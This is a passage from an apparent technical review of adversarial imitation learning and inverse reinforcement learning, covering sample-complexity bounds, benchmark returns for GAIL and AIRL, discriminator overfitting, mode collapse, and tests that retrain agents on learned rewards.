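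*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) replaces the worst-case bound with one that depends on how much the expert's total reward varies. Its algorithm, MB-AIL, also learns a model of the environment. If total reward lies between 0 and 1, the number of demonstrations needed grows as $\sigma_E^2/\epsilon^2 + 1/\epsilon$, where $\sigma_E^2$ is the variance of the expert's total reward under the least favourable reward in the class. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, the first term is 2,500 when the standard deviation is 0.5 and 25 when it is 0.05. The second term is 100 in both cases.

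Li and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the $\sigma_E^2/\epsilon^2$ term in general. Their lower bound on episodes is much less informative because it contains the factor $e^{-N}$, which is about 0.00005 with ten demonstrations and practically zero at the number of demonstrations the same theorem usually requires.

According to *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, starting the loop from a cloned policy helps little in practice because the first reward is still random, so the first updates push a good policy in arbitrary directions. The proposed algorithm, CoPT-AIL, also initialises the reward, using the log-probability that the cloned policy gives to each action. For a softly rational expert, this log-probability approximates the advantage, the same shaped version of the true reward that AIRL's unrestricted $f$ recovers. This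 is good enough for imitation in the same environment.

The paper proves that pretraining the reward reduces the starting reward error to about $C|S||A|H^2/(KN)$, for $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions, $H$ steps per episode, $K$ episodes and $N$ demonstrations. $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the cloned policy and the expert visit a state. If a cloned driving policy leaves the road in 10% of runs and the expert does in 0.1%, $C$ is at least 100. The bound also includes a term, $\sqrt{|S||A|H^2/N}$, that extra episodes cannot reduce. With 100 states, five actions, 20 steps and 80 demonstrations, this term is 50 before constants and logarithms, although no policy can earn a total reward above 20. The theorem explains why pretraining the reward helps, but its bound is too loose to predict performance from a small data set.

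### How two regularisers produce a faster rate

Zhou and colleagues improve the dependence on $\epsilon$ by changing the objective. Their algorithm, Dually Regularized AIL, gives the learner a penalty of weight $\tau$ for departing from a reference policy, and gives its opponent, who chooses the reward, a penalty of weight $\alpha$ on squared rewards:

$$L(\pi,r) = J_r(\pi_E) - J_r(\pi) - \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(\omega\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r_h^2] + (1-\omega)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_h^2]\Big)$$

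Here $J_r$ is the expected total reward minus the penalty on the policy, $r_h$ is the reward at step $h$, and $\omega$ divides the second penalty between the expert's behaviour and the learner's.

The reward penalty limits how much the opponent can gain from sampling error. Suppose the learner already matches the 80/20 expert, but a sample of 100 expert choices contains 84 left turns, a typical error. If rewards can range from −1 to 1 without a penalty, the opponent chooses +1 for left and −1 for right and gains 0.08 from an error that has nothing to do with the learner. With $\alpha = 1$, the opponent's best choice is 0.05 for left and −0.20 for right, for a gain of 0.005. With 10,000 choices, the typical error is ten times smaller, so the unpenalised gain falls to 0.008, but the penalised gain falls a hundredfold to 0.00005. In general, sampling error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ and the penalised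 gain is proportional to its square, so the penalised gain shrinks as $1/N$.

The policy penalty has a similar effect on planning. Without it, a small error in the estimated values of left and right can flip the learner's choice when the two are nearly equal, and the loss can be as large as the error. With the penalty, the best policy changes smoothly with the estimates. If $\tau = 1$ and the best policy goes left 80% of the time, an error of 0.1 in the difference between the two values causes a loss of about 0.0008, and an error of 0.01 causes a hundredth of that loss.

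The full proof must also account for a reward that keeps changing while the algorithm reuses the same demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues use half of the reward penalty's curvature to stabilise the updates and the other half to cancel the sampling errors. The resulting bound is proportional to $1/K + 1/N$, ignoring logarithmic factors and the richness of the function classes.

| Target error $\epsilon$ | Samples if the need grows as $1/\epsilon$ | Samples if it grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ |
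|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The constants can outweigh this advantage. The new bound on the number of episodes grows as $H^5/(\tau\epsilon)$, compared with $H^4/\epsilon^2$ for OPT-AIL. If the other factors were equal, the new bound would be smaller only when $\epsilon$ is below $\tau/H$, which is 0.001 for a 100-step task with $\tau = 0.1$.

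### What the faster rate applies to

The quantity that shrinks as $1/K + 1/N$ is a *regularised saddle-point gap*:

$$\sup_{r \in \mathcal{R}} L(\bar\pi, r) - \inf_{\pi} L(\pi, \bar r)$$

The policy $\bar\pi$ is one of the $K$ rounds' policies, drawn at random at the start of each run, and $\bar r$ is the average of all the rewards. The gap is the sum of what the opponent could gain by switching to the best reward in the class $\mathcal{R}$ and what the learner could gain by switching to the best policy. It does not measure the distance from $\bar r$ to the demonstrator's reward, and it gives no guarantee for the final round's policy. As with any restricted class, it also gives no guarantee under rewards outside $\mathcal{R}$.

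The learner can differ from the expert even when the gap is zero. In the 80/20 example, with $\alpha = 1$, $\omega = 0.5$ and a reference policy that chooses evenly, the learner at the saddle point goes left about 78% of the time when $\tau = 0.1$ and 66% when $\tau = 1$. In the first case, the learned rewards are about 0.03 for left and −0.10 for right. These rewards balance the penalties and do not measure how much the expert prefers left. A better reference policy, such as an accurate clone, would reduce the difference between the learner and the expert.

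To make the ordinary imitation gap small, an engineer has to reduce the penalties $\alpha$ and $\tau$ along with $\epsilon$. But the bounds on $N$ and $K$ contain $1/(\alpha\epsilon)$ and $1/(\tau\epsilon)$, so if $\alpha$ and $\tau$ are proportional to $\epsilon$, both bounds again scale as $1/\epsilon^2$.

### Rates for the reward itself

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) bounds the error in a recovered reward. The result applies to IRL with an entropy bonus of weight $\beta$ and a reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. The theorem describes the exact solution for $n$ demonstrations in an environment where the program can plan, so it does not cover whether alternating updates reach that solution. If different feature weights always lead to different behaviour, the squared error in those weights falls as $1/n$. For deterministic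 environments and an expert whose reward is such a weighted sum, a lower bound shows that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

In the 80/20 example, if the reward for right is fixed at 0, the only weight is the reward for left, and its true value with $\beta = 1$ is $\ln 4$, or 1.39. The typical error in estimating it from $n$ choices is about $2.5/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.25 for 100 choices and 0.025 for 10,000. The $1/n$ rate applies to the square of this error, so the estimated reward converges at the slower rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$. The theorem also scales each error by its effect on behaviour. For an expert who goes left 99% of the time, the typical error in the weight is four times as large, but the scaled error is the same.

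The assumption about the weights removes the ambiguity that the recordings leave. The assumption would fail if the action "right" had its own weight, because only the difference between the two rewards affects behaviour. The method also takes $\beta$ as given, although it can't be determined from the recordings. If no reward in the class explains the expert's behaviour, the weights still converge to the best fit at the same rate, so fast convergence is not evidence that the class contains the expert's goal.

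*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also proves optimal convergence rates for estimating a particular "least-squares" reward, after fitting the expert's policy by penalised maximum likelihood. A policy in one environment determines the reward only up to one free number per state, so convergence to the least-squares reward does not show that the expert had that reward.

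### Behavioural cloning without a loop

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that simple cloning can match the fastest of these rates. Their method picks the policy that gives the expert's recorded actions the highest probability. Suppose the expert is deterministic and is one of a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the imitation gap is then at most

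$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward. With 1,000 candidates, $R = 1$ and 95% confidence, a gap of 0.01 takes about 8,500 trajectories and a gap of 0.001 about 85,000. The learner needs no episodes of its own.

Foster and colleagues count whole runs, which avoids the accumulation of small errors in the usual account of cloning. The clone and the expert pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement during a run is the same whichever of them chooses the actions. A run with a disagreement loses at most $R$, however long the run lasts. Longer tasks still need more data if the total reward grows with their length, or if the clone has to learn a separate rule for every step.

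A random expert is harder to copy. Estimating the 80/20 expert's share of left turns to within one percentage point takes about 1,600 observed choices, and estimating it to within a tenth of a point takes about 160,000. Foster and colleagues prove that this $1/\epsilon^2$ growth is unavoidable in general, even for a learner that can ask the expert for advice during training.

| Method | Quantity that falls below $\epsilon$ | Demonstrations | Episodes |
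|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, deterministic expert | Imitation gap | $1/\epsilon$ | None |
| Cloning, random expert | Imitation gap | $1/\epsilon^2$ | None |
| OPT-AIL | Imitation gap | $1/\epsilon^2$ | $1/\epsilon^2$ |
| MB-AIL | Largest gap under any reward in the class | $\sigma_E^2/\epsilon^2 + 1/\epsilon$ | $1/\epsilon^2$ |
| IRL with linear rewards | KL divergence between trajectories, above the best fit | $1/\epsilon$ | Environment known |
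| Dually Regularized AIL | Regularised saddle-point gap | $1/\epsilon$ | $1/\epsilon$ |

The imitation gap can be proportional to the square root of the KL divergence in the fifth row, so a gap of $\epsilon$ can again require $1/\epsilon^2$ demonstrations.

Adversarial methods can still need fewer demonstrations if the reward is simpler than the policy. Li and colleagues point out that the amount of data needed depends on the number of candidate policies for cloning and on the number of candidate rewards for MB-AIL. With a single candidate reward, MB-AIL needs no demonstrations. Cloning has the advantage when the expert is deterministic and the environment is unpredictable, because it only has to copy the expert's actions, whereas MB-AIL compares total rewards that also reflect chance events in the recordings. Li and colleagues call this difference fundamental, but MB-TAIL, an earlier adversarial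 method, needs a number of demonstrations that scales as $1/\epsilon$ for deterministic experts when the numbers of states and actions are finite.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that behavioral cloning with a given class of policies is equivalent to their form of IRL with rewards $\beta\log\pi(a \mid s)$, one for each policy $\pi$ in the class. With these rewards, the min-max problem returns the cloned policy, and the learned reward contains no information about the expert's goal beyond what is in that policy.

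## Control experiments: returns, oscillation, discriminator overfitting and mode collapse

GAIL often works well in practice, even though the convergence proofs don't cover its usual implementation with neural networks, small gradient steps and a fixed set of recordings. In its first tests, in 2016, the learner usually performed almost as well as the expert. Later experiments confirm much of this success but also show that performance can swing widely during training and that the discriminator can rely on differences between the learner and the expert that don't help the learner improve.

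### Returns in the first tests

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, ranging from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid walk. For each task, they trained an expert by reinforcement learning on the true reward. They gave GAIL only recordings of the expert, with about 50 state-action pairs from each run, and then scored the resulting policy on the true reward. On a scale where a random policy gets 0% and the expert gets 100%, GAIL scored at least 70% in every test but one. The table shows average returns (total reward per run) with the smallest data set for each of the six tasks that used MuJoCo, a physics simulator.

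| Task | Recordings | Random policy | Expert | Behavioural cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 4 | −282 | 4,463 | −494 | 4,516 |
| Hopper | 4 | 14 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,614 |
| Walker | 4 | 1 | 6,717 | 32 | 4,878 |
| Ant | 4 | −70 | 4,228 | 1,612 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 123 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 10,201 |
| Reacher | 4 | −43 | −4 | −11 | −67 |

GAIL's most impressive result is on Humanoid, where it matched the expert with 80 recordings, while behavioural cloning reached only 59% with 240. GAIL learned from about 4,000 recorded state-action pairs but generated 75 million of its own during training, which Ho and Ermon say is comparable to what the experts needed to learn from the true reward.

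The exception was Reacher, in which an arm reaches for a target. With four recordings and no entropy bonus, GAIL did worse than a random policy. Its returns varied enormously across seven training runs, so some runs probably failed completely. A small entropy bonus improved the average to −32, still well behind cloning. With 11 recordings, GAIL and cloning both scored about −6. Ho and Ermon don't report repeated training runs for the five walking and running robots, so those scores don't show how much results vary between runs.

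Cloning looks much stronger in later comparisons. Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) ran both methods on five MuJoCo robots using *imitation*, a library of imitation algorithms. Cloning scored at least 83% on all five. GAIL beat it on four, usually by a small margin, but lost on Half-Cheetah, where it scored 3,010 against cloning's 3,446. The sparse recordings very likely explain much of the gap in the 2016 results, since cloning has nothing else to learn from and does badly when the data is thinned. Later researchers have copied this practice, keeping only every 20th state-action pair to make the tasks harder.

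GAIL also does less well on Atari video games. *C-GAIL* lists returns for five of them. In Hero, the expert scored 27,814 and GAIL scored 13,943. In BeamRider, the expert scored 2,637 and GAIL scored 1,088. These results call for some caution because the paper reports an average expert score of 21.32 in Pong, where the highest possible score is 21.

### Rewards for staying upright

Some of GAIL's early success could have come from a side effect of its reward. In Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid, a run ends early if the robot falls, and GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is always positive. If the discriminator has learned nothing and outputs 0.1 for every state-action pair, each step gives a reward of 0.105. A robot that stays up for 1,000 steps then gets a total of 105, while one that falls after 100 steps gets 10.5, so the robot learns to stay upright without any information about the expert.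 If the reward were $\log D$ instead, each step would give a reward of −2.3, and the robot would do best to fall over immediately.

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect as part of a study that trained more than 500,000 agents. In tasks where runs can end early, GAIL's reward did much better than the alternatives. The advantage disappeared when the study added an *absorbing state*, an artificial state that the learner enters after a fall and stays in for the remaining time. The discriminator can then score what follows a fall, so ending a run early no longer avoids further scoring. Orsini and colleagues conclude that without this correction, the bias in the reward drives much of the learning.

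However, the bias doesn't explain all of GAIL's success. Half-Cheetah runs have a fixed length, and GAIL matched the expert there in 2016. Gleave and colleagues also changed Hopper, Walker and Ant so that a fall no longer ends the run, and GAIL still scored about 101%, 99% and 90%.

### Measured oscillation

*C-GAIL* measures oscillation most directly. Its first experiment compares GAIL-DAC, the variant that uses a replay buffer, with and without the penalty that pulls the discriminator's output towards 0.5. It covers Half-Cheetah, Ant, Hopper, Reacher and Walker, with four recordings and five random seeds (independent training runs) for each.

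GAIL-DAC's returns oscillated throughout training on Walker, and on Reacher they kept spiking after the learner had matched the expert. With the penalty, the oscillation range shrank about tenfold on Ant and more than threefold on Walker, and training was about five times faster on Hopper and twice as fast on Half-Cheetah.

The paper also measures how closely the learner's states match the expert's, using the *Wasserstein distance* between states recorded over 100 runs of each policy. This is the smallest average distance the states in one set would have to move to match the other set. Near the end of training, the penalty more than halved this distance on all five tasks. This is better evidence of imitation than the return, because two policies can get the same return by behaving very differently.

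The second experiment uses the original GAIL and the code and protocol of Gleave and colleagues. The numbers after ± are standard deviations.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | GAIL with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,408 | 2,087 ± 187 | 2,411 ± 21 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,465 | 3,293 ± 239 | 3,435 ± 50 |
| Hopper | 2,631 | 2,579 ± 85 | 2,636 ± 8 |
| Swimmer | 298 | 295 ± 3 | 298 ± 0 |
| Walker | 2,631 | 2,589 ± 121 | 2,633 ± 12 |

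The penalty raised the average return by a large margin only on Ant. If each figure comes from five runs, as in the protocol, the differences on Half-Cheetah, Hopper and Walker could be chance. Variation fell much more consistently, by a factor of roughly five to eleven on every task except Swimmer, where there was little to begin with. So on most of these tasks, instability lowers GAIL's average return only slightly, but it makes any single training run less reliable. The penalty worked at all three strengths the paper tested, from 0.1 to 10, so it doesn't seem to need careful tuning.

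More recent methods haven't eliminated the problem. In *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) trained simulated humanoids on recordings of human movement with Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP). AMP is similar to GAIL, but its discriminator judges pairs of successive states instead of states and actions. In one example, the learner eventually mastered a stylised walk, but its performance fluctuated throughout training and declined markedly at 16 million samples. In *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning*, Li, Huang and Su (2025) report that adversarial training can remain unstable even when the learner plans with a *world model*, a learned simulation of its environment.

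Keeping the best version of the policy deals with such a decline, but identifying that version requires knowing the true reward. An engineer who uses imitation because nobody can write down the reward can't do this, and may deploy the learner when its performance is low.

### The disagreement over AIRL on Ant

In the second *C-GAIL* experiment, AIRL scored −121 on Ant, only about 8% of the way from a random policy (−349) to the expert (2,408). Yet AIRL's original paper reports that it nearly matched GAIL on a robot also called Ant.

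| Source | AIRL | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 1,239 | 1,359 | 1,538 |
| Gleave and colleagues | −110 | 2,126 | 2,408 |
| *C-GAIL* | −121 | 2,087 | 2,408 |

The two poor results are not independent, because *C-GAIL* used the code of Gleave and colleagues. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) supports the original result. On that paper's Ant task, with 20 recordings and five trials, AIRL averaged 646 and GAIL 739.

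Gleave and colleagues point out that the original AIRL experiments used a custom version of Ant. The library's version also differs from the standard one, since the robot's position is always part of the state and a fall doesn't end the run. These changes could affect the results, but GAIL worked in the same environment, so they can't be the whole explanation.

AIRL uses the learner's own action probabilities, which may make it more sensitive to the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm. Orsini and colleagues found that this significantly hurt performance, mainly because it worked badly with an algorithm that reuses old experience. Fu and colleagues used Ho and Ermon's capped policy step, which learns only from fresh experience. Settings also matter. On Half-Cheetah, where the expert scored 3,465, AIRL scored 3,444 in the library's own benchmark but only 1,837 in *C-GAIL*, which used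 the same code base. A proper test would run both implementations on both versions of Ant with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, but none of these papers did so. The −121 is therefore weak evidence against AIRL as a method, though it does show how fragile AIRL can be.

In Fu and colleagues' original results, restricting AIRL to state-only rewards also lowered the learner's return from 1,840 to 892 on Half-Cheetah and from 1,239 to 1,089 on Ant. In the 2018 comparison, the Half-Cheetah return fell from 1,826 to 121. The state-only version, which has the strongest case for recovering the goal, can therefore be a considerably worse imitator.

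### How a discriminator overfits

The discriminator is trained with only a small sample of the expert's behaviour. In Ho and Ermon's smallest Ant test, this sample was about 200 state-action pairs of 119 numbers each, and the discriminator had about 22,000 weights, enough to memorise the pairs. Suppose it outputs 0.99 for those pairs and 0.01 for everything else. It then classifies every example correctly, but a learner that walks almost exactly like the expert gets the same reward, 0.01 per step, as one that lies on its back, so the reward doesn't indicate which is better.

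The discriminator can reach the same result by relying on a single irrelevant difference, such as a brighter room in the expert's recordings. This kind of overfitting is harder to detect than memorisation, because the discriminator will also classify new recordings from the bright room correctly.

Reacher may be an example. The arm's state includes the target's position, which changes from run to run, so four recordings contain only four targets. A discriminator could recognise those targets and ignore how the arm moves. This would explain why GAIL failed with four recordings and recovered with 11, though Ho and Ermon did not test this explanation.

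Żołna and colleagues studied irrelevant features in robots that learn to handle objects from camera images. They take a set of images that contain no information about the task, such as frames from the start of a run, before the robot has done anything, and train the discriminator so that it cannot tell expert from learner on them. This keeps the discriminator from relying on brightness or the initial arrangement of the scene. Robots trained this way clearly outperformed those trained with ordinary GAIL. An engineer must supply images that really are irrelevant, and so provides part of the knowledge about the goal.

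Overfitting also gets worse when the discriminator has fewer examples to learn from. Fu and colleagues tested GAN-GCL, whose discriminator classifies whole trajectories, so 50 recordings give it only 50 positive examples instead of one for every step. GAN-GCL scored 461 on Ant, against 1,239 for AIRL, and did no better than a random policy on Swimmer. They attribute these results to overfitting and to the noisier estimates that come from classifying whole trajectories.

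### Tests with a frozen policy

Diwan and colleagues measured how easily a discriminator can distinguish a policy's movements from human motion. They used AMP to train a policy to walk from 74 clips of human motion, stopped updating the policy after 0.5, 2 or 5 million samples, and then retrained the discriminator. In every case, the discriminator's accuracy reached 100% within 75 training iterations. Its output for the policy's movements fell to almost zero, as did the slope of that output, so small improvements in the policy's movements would have barely changed the reward.

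In another test, Diwan and colleagues paused the policy's training after 2, 5 or 10 million samples and let the discriminator continue training. The rewards for the paused policy varied widely between runs. Some variation is natural because the humanoid starts each run in a different pose, but the variation was smaller when the policy had trained for longer. They suggest that as a policy improves, it makes fewer movements in regions where the discriminator has no training data.

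They also gave the discriminator increasingly distorted expert movements. The average score fell as the distortion grew, as it should. But the scores at each level of distortion varied a lot compared with their average, so a learner whose movements became more like the expert's could easily receive a lower reward.

These tests show that the learner remained easy to distinguish from the expert after substantial training. The discriminator may be less accurate in normal training, where the policy keeps changing and the discriminator gets only a few updates to adjust. Perfect separation may also be unavoidable with human recordings, because a simulated body with motors at its joints can't reproduce human movement exactly, and jerky motion is easy to recognise. When AMP finished training on the walking task, the jerk of the body (how abruptly its acceleration changes) was 736 m/s³, compared with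 130 for the human recordings. AMP still learned to walk. Diwan and colleagues say it is still unclear why adversarial methods work as well as they do, and suggest that the changing inputs may keep the discriminator from becoming perfect.

### Regularising the discriminator

A natural remedy is to prevent the discriminator from becoming too accurate. Orsini and colleagues compared seven ways of doing so.

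| Regulariser | How it works |
|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | Penalises an output that changes too steeply as the input changes |
| Spectral normalisation | Limits how much each layer of the network can amplify a change in its input |
| Mixup | Trains on blends of expert and learner data, with blended labels |
| PUGAIL loss | Treats the learner's data as unlabelled, since some of it may be as good as the expert's |
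| Dropout | Switches off random parts of the network during training |
| Weight decay | Pulls the network's weights towards zero |
| Entropy bonus | Rewards outputs close to 0.5 |

The study used ten combinations of task and data set, each with 11 recordings. Five of the tasks involved walking and running robots, and the others required a five-fingered hand to turn a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. The experimenters first trained more than 120,000 agents with randomly chosen settings, removed the settings that were clearly bad, and then trained over 250,000 more agents. Varying the settings together matters because the best regulariser depends strongly on the discriminator's learning rate, so changing only the regulariser could easily lead to the wrong choice.

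Spectral normalisation was the best regulariser overall. But dropout and weight decay, which come from ordinary supervised learning, often did as well as methods designed for adversarial training, such as the gradient penalty. Regularisation made an important difference only on Humanoid and harder tasks. Earlier papers often tested only easier robots, on which learners could do extremely well without it, so many earlier claims for particular regularisers rest on weak evidence.

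Other ways of limiting the discriminator also helped. Its best learning rate could be 100 to 300 times lower than the learner's, and a discriminator with one hidden layer did best on every task. Drawing negative examples from as large a stock of past behaviour as possible also worked best. This agrees with the theoretical case for keeping old negatives, although the study doesn't show whether the benefit came from less cycling or just from more data.

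The scores in this study average the return over the whole of training, so they favour fast learning. They also reflect well-tuned agents, because Orsini and colleagues report the 95th percentile for each option, which is roughly what an engineer could expect from the best of 13 random settings. A method could therefore rank highly and still fail often with untuned settings, or become unstable late in training.

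Most of these regularisers limit how finely the discriminator can divide up its inputs, which makes memorisation harder but does much less to stop the discriminator from using irrelevant features. Even a very smooth discriminator can tell a bright room from a dark one, because the difference is large and simple. An *information bottleneck*, another common remedy, has the same weakness. It limits how many bits of information about each input can reach the discriminator's final decision. This rules out memorising hundreds of examples, but the discriminator can still use whether the room is bright or dark, which takes only one bit. The gradient penalty doesn't guarantee stability either, since Diwan and colleagues used one when they trained AMP.

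### How mode collapse gets in

Mode collapse can occur only if something stops the learner from exactly matching the expert's occupancy measure.

One possible problem is the form of the policy. For continuous controls, engineers often use a policy that draws each action from a single bell curve, as Diwan and colleagues do. Suppose an expert avoids an obstacle by steering 10 degrees left 80% of the time and 10 degrees right 20% of the time, with a standard deviation of 1 degree around each. A learner with one bell curve of the same standard deviation can't copy both routes. The best compromise then depends on the divergence that the algorithm minimises. GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence. AIRL's reward corresponds to the KL divergence of the learner from the expert, and a later variant called FAIRL uses the KL divergence of the expert from the learner.

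| Learner's average steering | Jensen–Shannon (GAIL) | KL, learner from expert (AIRL) | KL, expert from learner (FAIRL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees left | 0.15 | 0.22 | 39.5 |
| 6 degrees left | 1.28 | 8.2 | 31.5 |
| 10 degrees right | 0.85 | 1.6 | 159.5 |

GAIL and AIRL both favour 10 degrees left, which drops the expert's second route but avoids the obstacle. FAIRL favours 6 degrees left, the average of the expert's choices, which might hit the obstacle. Mode collapse is the better outcome here. However, GAIL and AIRL can also get stuck at 10 degrees right, the route the expert uses less often, because any small change from there makes the match worse.

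A more flexible policy would remove this obstacle. FAIRL's divergence would then have the advantage of heavily penalizing missing routes, but FAIRL did much worse than the other rewards in Orsini and colleagues' first round of experiments, mostly with algorithms that reuse old experience. They suspect that the exponential in its reward is the cause. If the discriminator rates a state-action pair as 50 times as likely to come from the expert as from the learner, FAIRL's reward has a magnitude of about 196, compared with 3.9 for GAIL's.

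Mode collapse can also result from unfinished training. Suppose the learner in the 80/20 example goes right only 0.1% of the time. The best discriminator gives right a reward of 5.3 and left a reward of 0.59, a strong incentive to go right more often. But the learner receives the higher reward only when it goes right, and there is a 37% chance that it never does so in a batch of 1,000 choices. If the probability of going right falls much lower, the learner may never find that route. An entropy bonus helps keep rare actions from becoming too unlikely, but it also makes the final policy more random than the expert.

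### Measuring missing behaviour

The benchmark returns provide almost no evidence about mode collapse. In each of Ho and Ermon's MuJoCo tests, a single trained agent supplied all the recordings, and such an agent usually has one way of walking. Even with a more varied expert, a policy that failed to learn one of the expert's routes could still earn a high return.

The human recordings that Diwan and colleagues used are more varied, including 74 clips of walking. Their main measure of imitation is the *pose error*, the average distance between the learner's body parts and the human's, after adjusting for differences in timing. They compare each of the learner's best runs with every clip and average the results. This average can't be used to detect a missing style. Suppose there are two styles of walking with an error of 1 between them. A learner that always uses the first style has errors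 of 0 and 1, which average 0.5, the same as for a learner that uses each style half the time.

The Wasserstein distance used in *C-GAIL* would distinguish these two learners. It would be 0.5 for the first, because half of its states would have to move a distance of 1, and 0 for the second. But the distance also grows with every other kind of error, and *C-GAIL* applied it to experts that were trained agents. Halving the distance is good evidence of closer matching, but it doesn't show that the learner recovered a missing behaviour. A convincing experiment would use an expert with several known routes and compare how often the learner and the expert took each one.

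### Rewards without an adversary

Some researchers rule out cycling between the discriminator and the learner by removing the discriminator and training a reward on the expert's data alone. In NEAR, Diwan and colleagues add random noise to the human movements at 50 different levels and train a network to identify the direction back to the originals. The network provides a score that rises smoothly as a movement gets closer to the recordings. They then freeze the network and use its score as the reward. They start with a version trained for heavy noise, which can guide even a very poor learner, and move to more precise versions as the learner improves.

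The results were roughly level with AMP's. The table gives the average pose error in metres and its standard deviation across five training runs.

| Movement | Clips | NEAR | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 ± 0.15 | 0.51 ± 0.07 |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 ± 0.17 | 0.65 ± 0.01 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 ± 0.05 | 0.32 ± 0.01 |
| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 ± 0.15 | 0.82 ± 0.09 |
| Mummy walk | 1 | 0.66 ± 0.39 | 0.41 ± 0.01 |
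| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 0.58 ± 0.10 |

NEAR produced smoother movement in most of the tasks. In walking, its jerk was 361 m/s³, about half of AMP's. But AMP had the lower pose error on four of the six movements and tied on walking, and its final results varied less between training runs on five. NEAR was especially weak with a single clip, because it has to model the expert's movements in detail, whereas AMP's discriminator only has to classify them. NEAR also has its own source of instability, because the reward often drops when the program switches to a more precise version of the reward function. So the experiment doesn't support the idea that removing the adversary makes imitation more reliable overall.

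Li, Huang and Su instead train a network on the expert's data to predict the output of another network, whose weights are random and fixed. The predictions are accurate for situations similar to that data and poor elsewhere, so their accuracy can serve as a reward. They train a second predictor on the learner's own behaviour and use it to subtract a small amount of reward for whatever the learner already does often. This encourages exploration early in training, when the learner is still far from anything the expert did. They report stable training and expert-level results on movement and object-handling tasks.

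Fixed rewards of this kind remove one problem but can make mode collapse optimal. In the 80/20 example, a reward that measures how common each action is among the expert's choices always scores left above right, so a learner that maximises it without an entropy bonus always goes left. GAIL avoids this because its reward for left falls once the learner goes left too often. An entropy bonus can restore the balance, but only if its weight suits the scale of the reward. If the reward is the logarithm of the expert's frequency, a weight of 1 gives exactly 80/20, and a weight of 0.5 gives about 94/6. Li, Huang and Su's second predictor works against mode collapse, but they normally give it very little weight.

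### Human experts and high returns

Most of these experiments use an expert trained on a known reward. This makes scoring easy and guarantees that the expert's goal is a sum of rewards for individual steps, as the theory assumes. A human demonstrator may have a goal that doesn't fit this form, and may hesitate, make mistakes or change approach halfway through.

Orsini and colleagues found that which methods work depends on whether the recordings come from trained agents or from people. On the hand tasks, where they had both kinds, AIRL's reward worked best with recordings from trained agents, while GAIL's worked best with human ones. Discriminators with fewer hidden units did significantly better on human data, which suggests that overfitting is a bigger problem there. On the door-opening task, the discriminator did better when it used only the states from the human recordings and ignored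 the actions. Orsini and colleagues conclude that artificial recordings are a poor substitute for human ones, and that testing only on artificial recordings may lead the field to develop algorithms that fail on human recordings.

A high return is also a poor test of whether the learner has matched the expert. *C-GAIL* includes results for DiffAIL, a version of GAIL with a more elaborate discriminator, trained on a single recording. DiffAIL scored 5,143 on Ant, where the expert scored 4,228. A learner that matched the expert would have earned the expert's return, so the extra 900 points are a sign that it was doing something else. Adding the penalty lowered the score to 4,207, close to the expert's, so the imitation was probably better.

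A high return also doesn't show that the learned objective is right. The absorbing-state experiments suggest that a reward with little information about the expert can still produce good scores if it encourages the robot to stay upright. *C-GAIL* gives a clearer example, because the penalty that improves imitation also pushes the learned reward towards a constant, and a constant reward gives a perfect stride the same score as a fall.

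## Experiments that train a new agent on the learned reward

A learner's success in the loop is weak evidence about the final reward, because many earlier versions of the reward also shaped its behaviour. A stronger test is to freeze the final reward, train a new agent on it from scratch, and score that agent by the true reward. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) recommends this test for learned rewards in general, and argues that a method whose reward works only for the original learner is at most a way of learning policies. An engineer who later wants to retrain with a stronger algorithm needs a reward that works without the original learner.

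The test is harder to pass in a changed environment. In the original environment, a constant reward fails because an agent learns nothing from it, but a shaped reward can pass. The courier's shaped reward trains a perfect courier until roadworks swap the roads. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a similar case in a simple grid world, where a reward was fitted directly to the true reward on an expert's moves. The fitted reward differed greatly from the true one, yet agents trained on either got almost identical returns in two environments. In a new environment with an object that destroys the goal, the fitted reward would send the agent to that object, and its true return would be zero.

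The new agent may also fail the test because its training went wrong. Its score on the frozen reward helps show whether this happened. If it matches or beats the discarded learner on the frozen reward but scores badly on the true reward, the frozen reward is at fault. If it scores badly on both, it may not have trained well enough to test the reward.

### AIRL's three transfer tests

Fu and colleagues tested AIRL's rewards in three changed environments, comparing rewards that depend only on the state with rewards that can also depend on the action.

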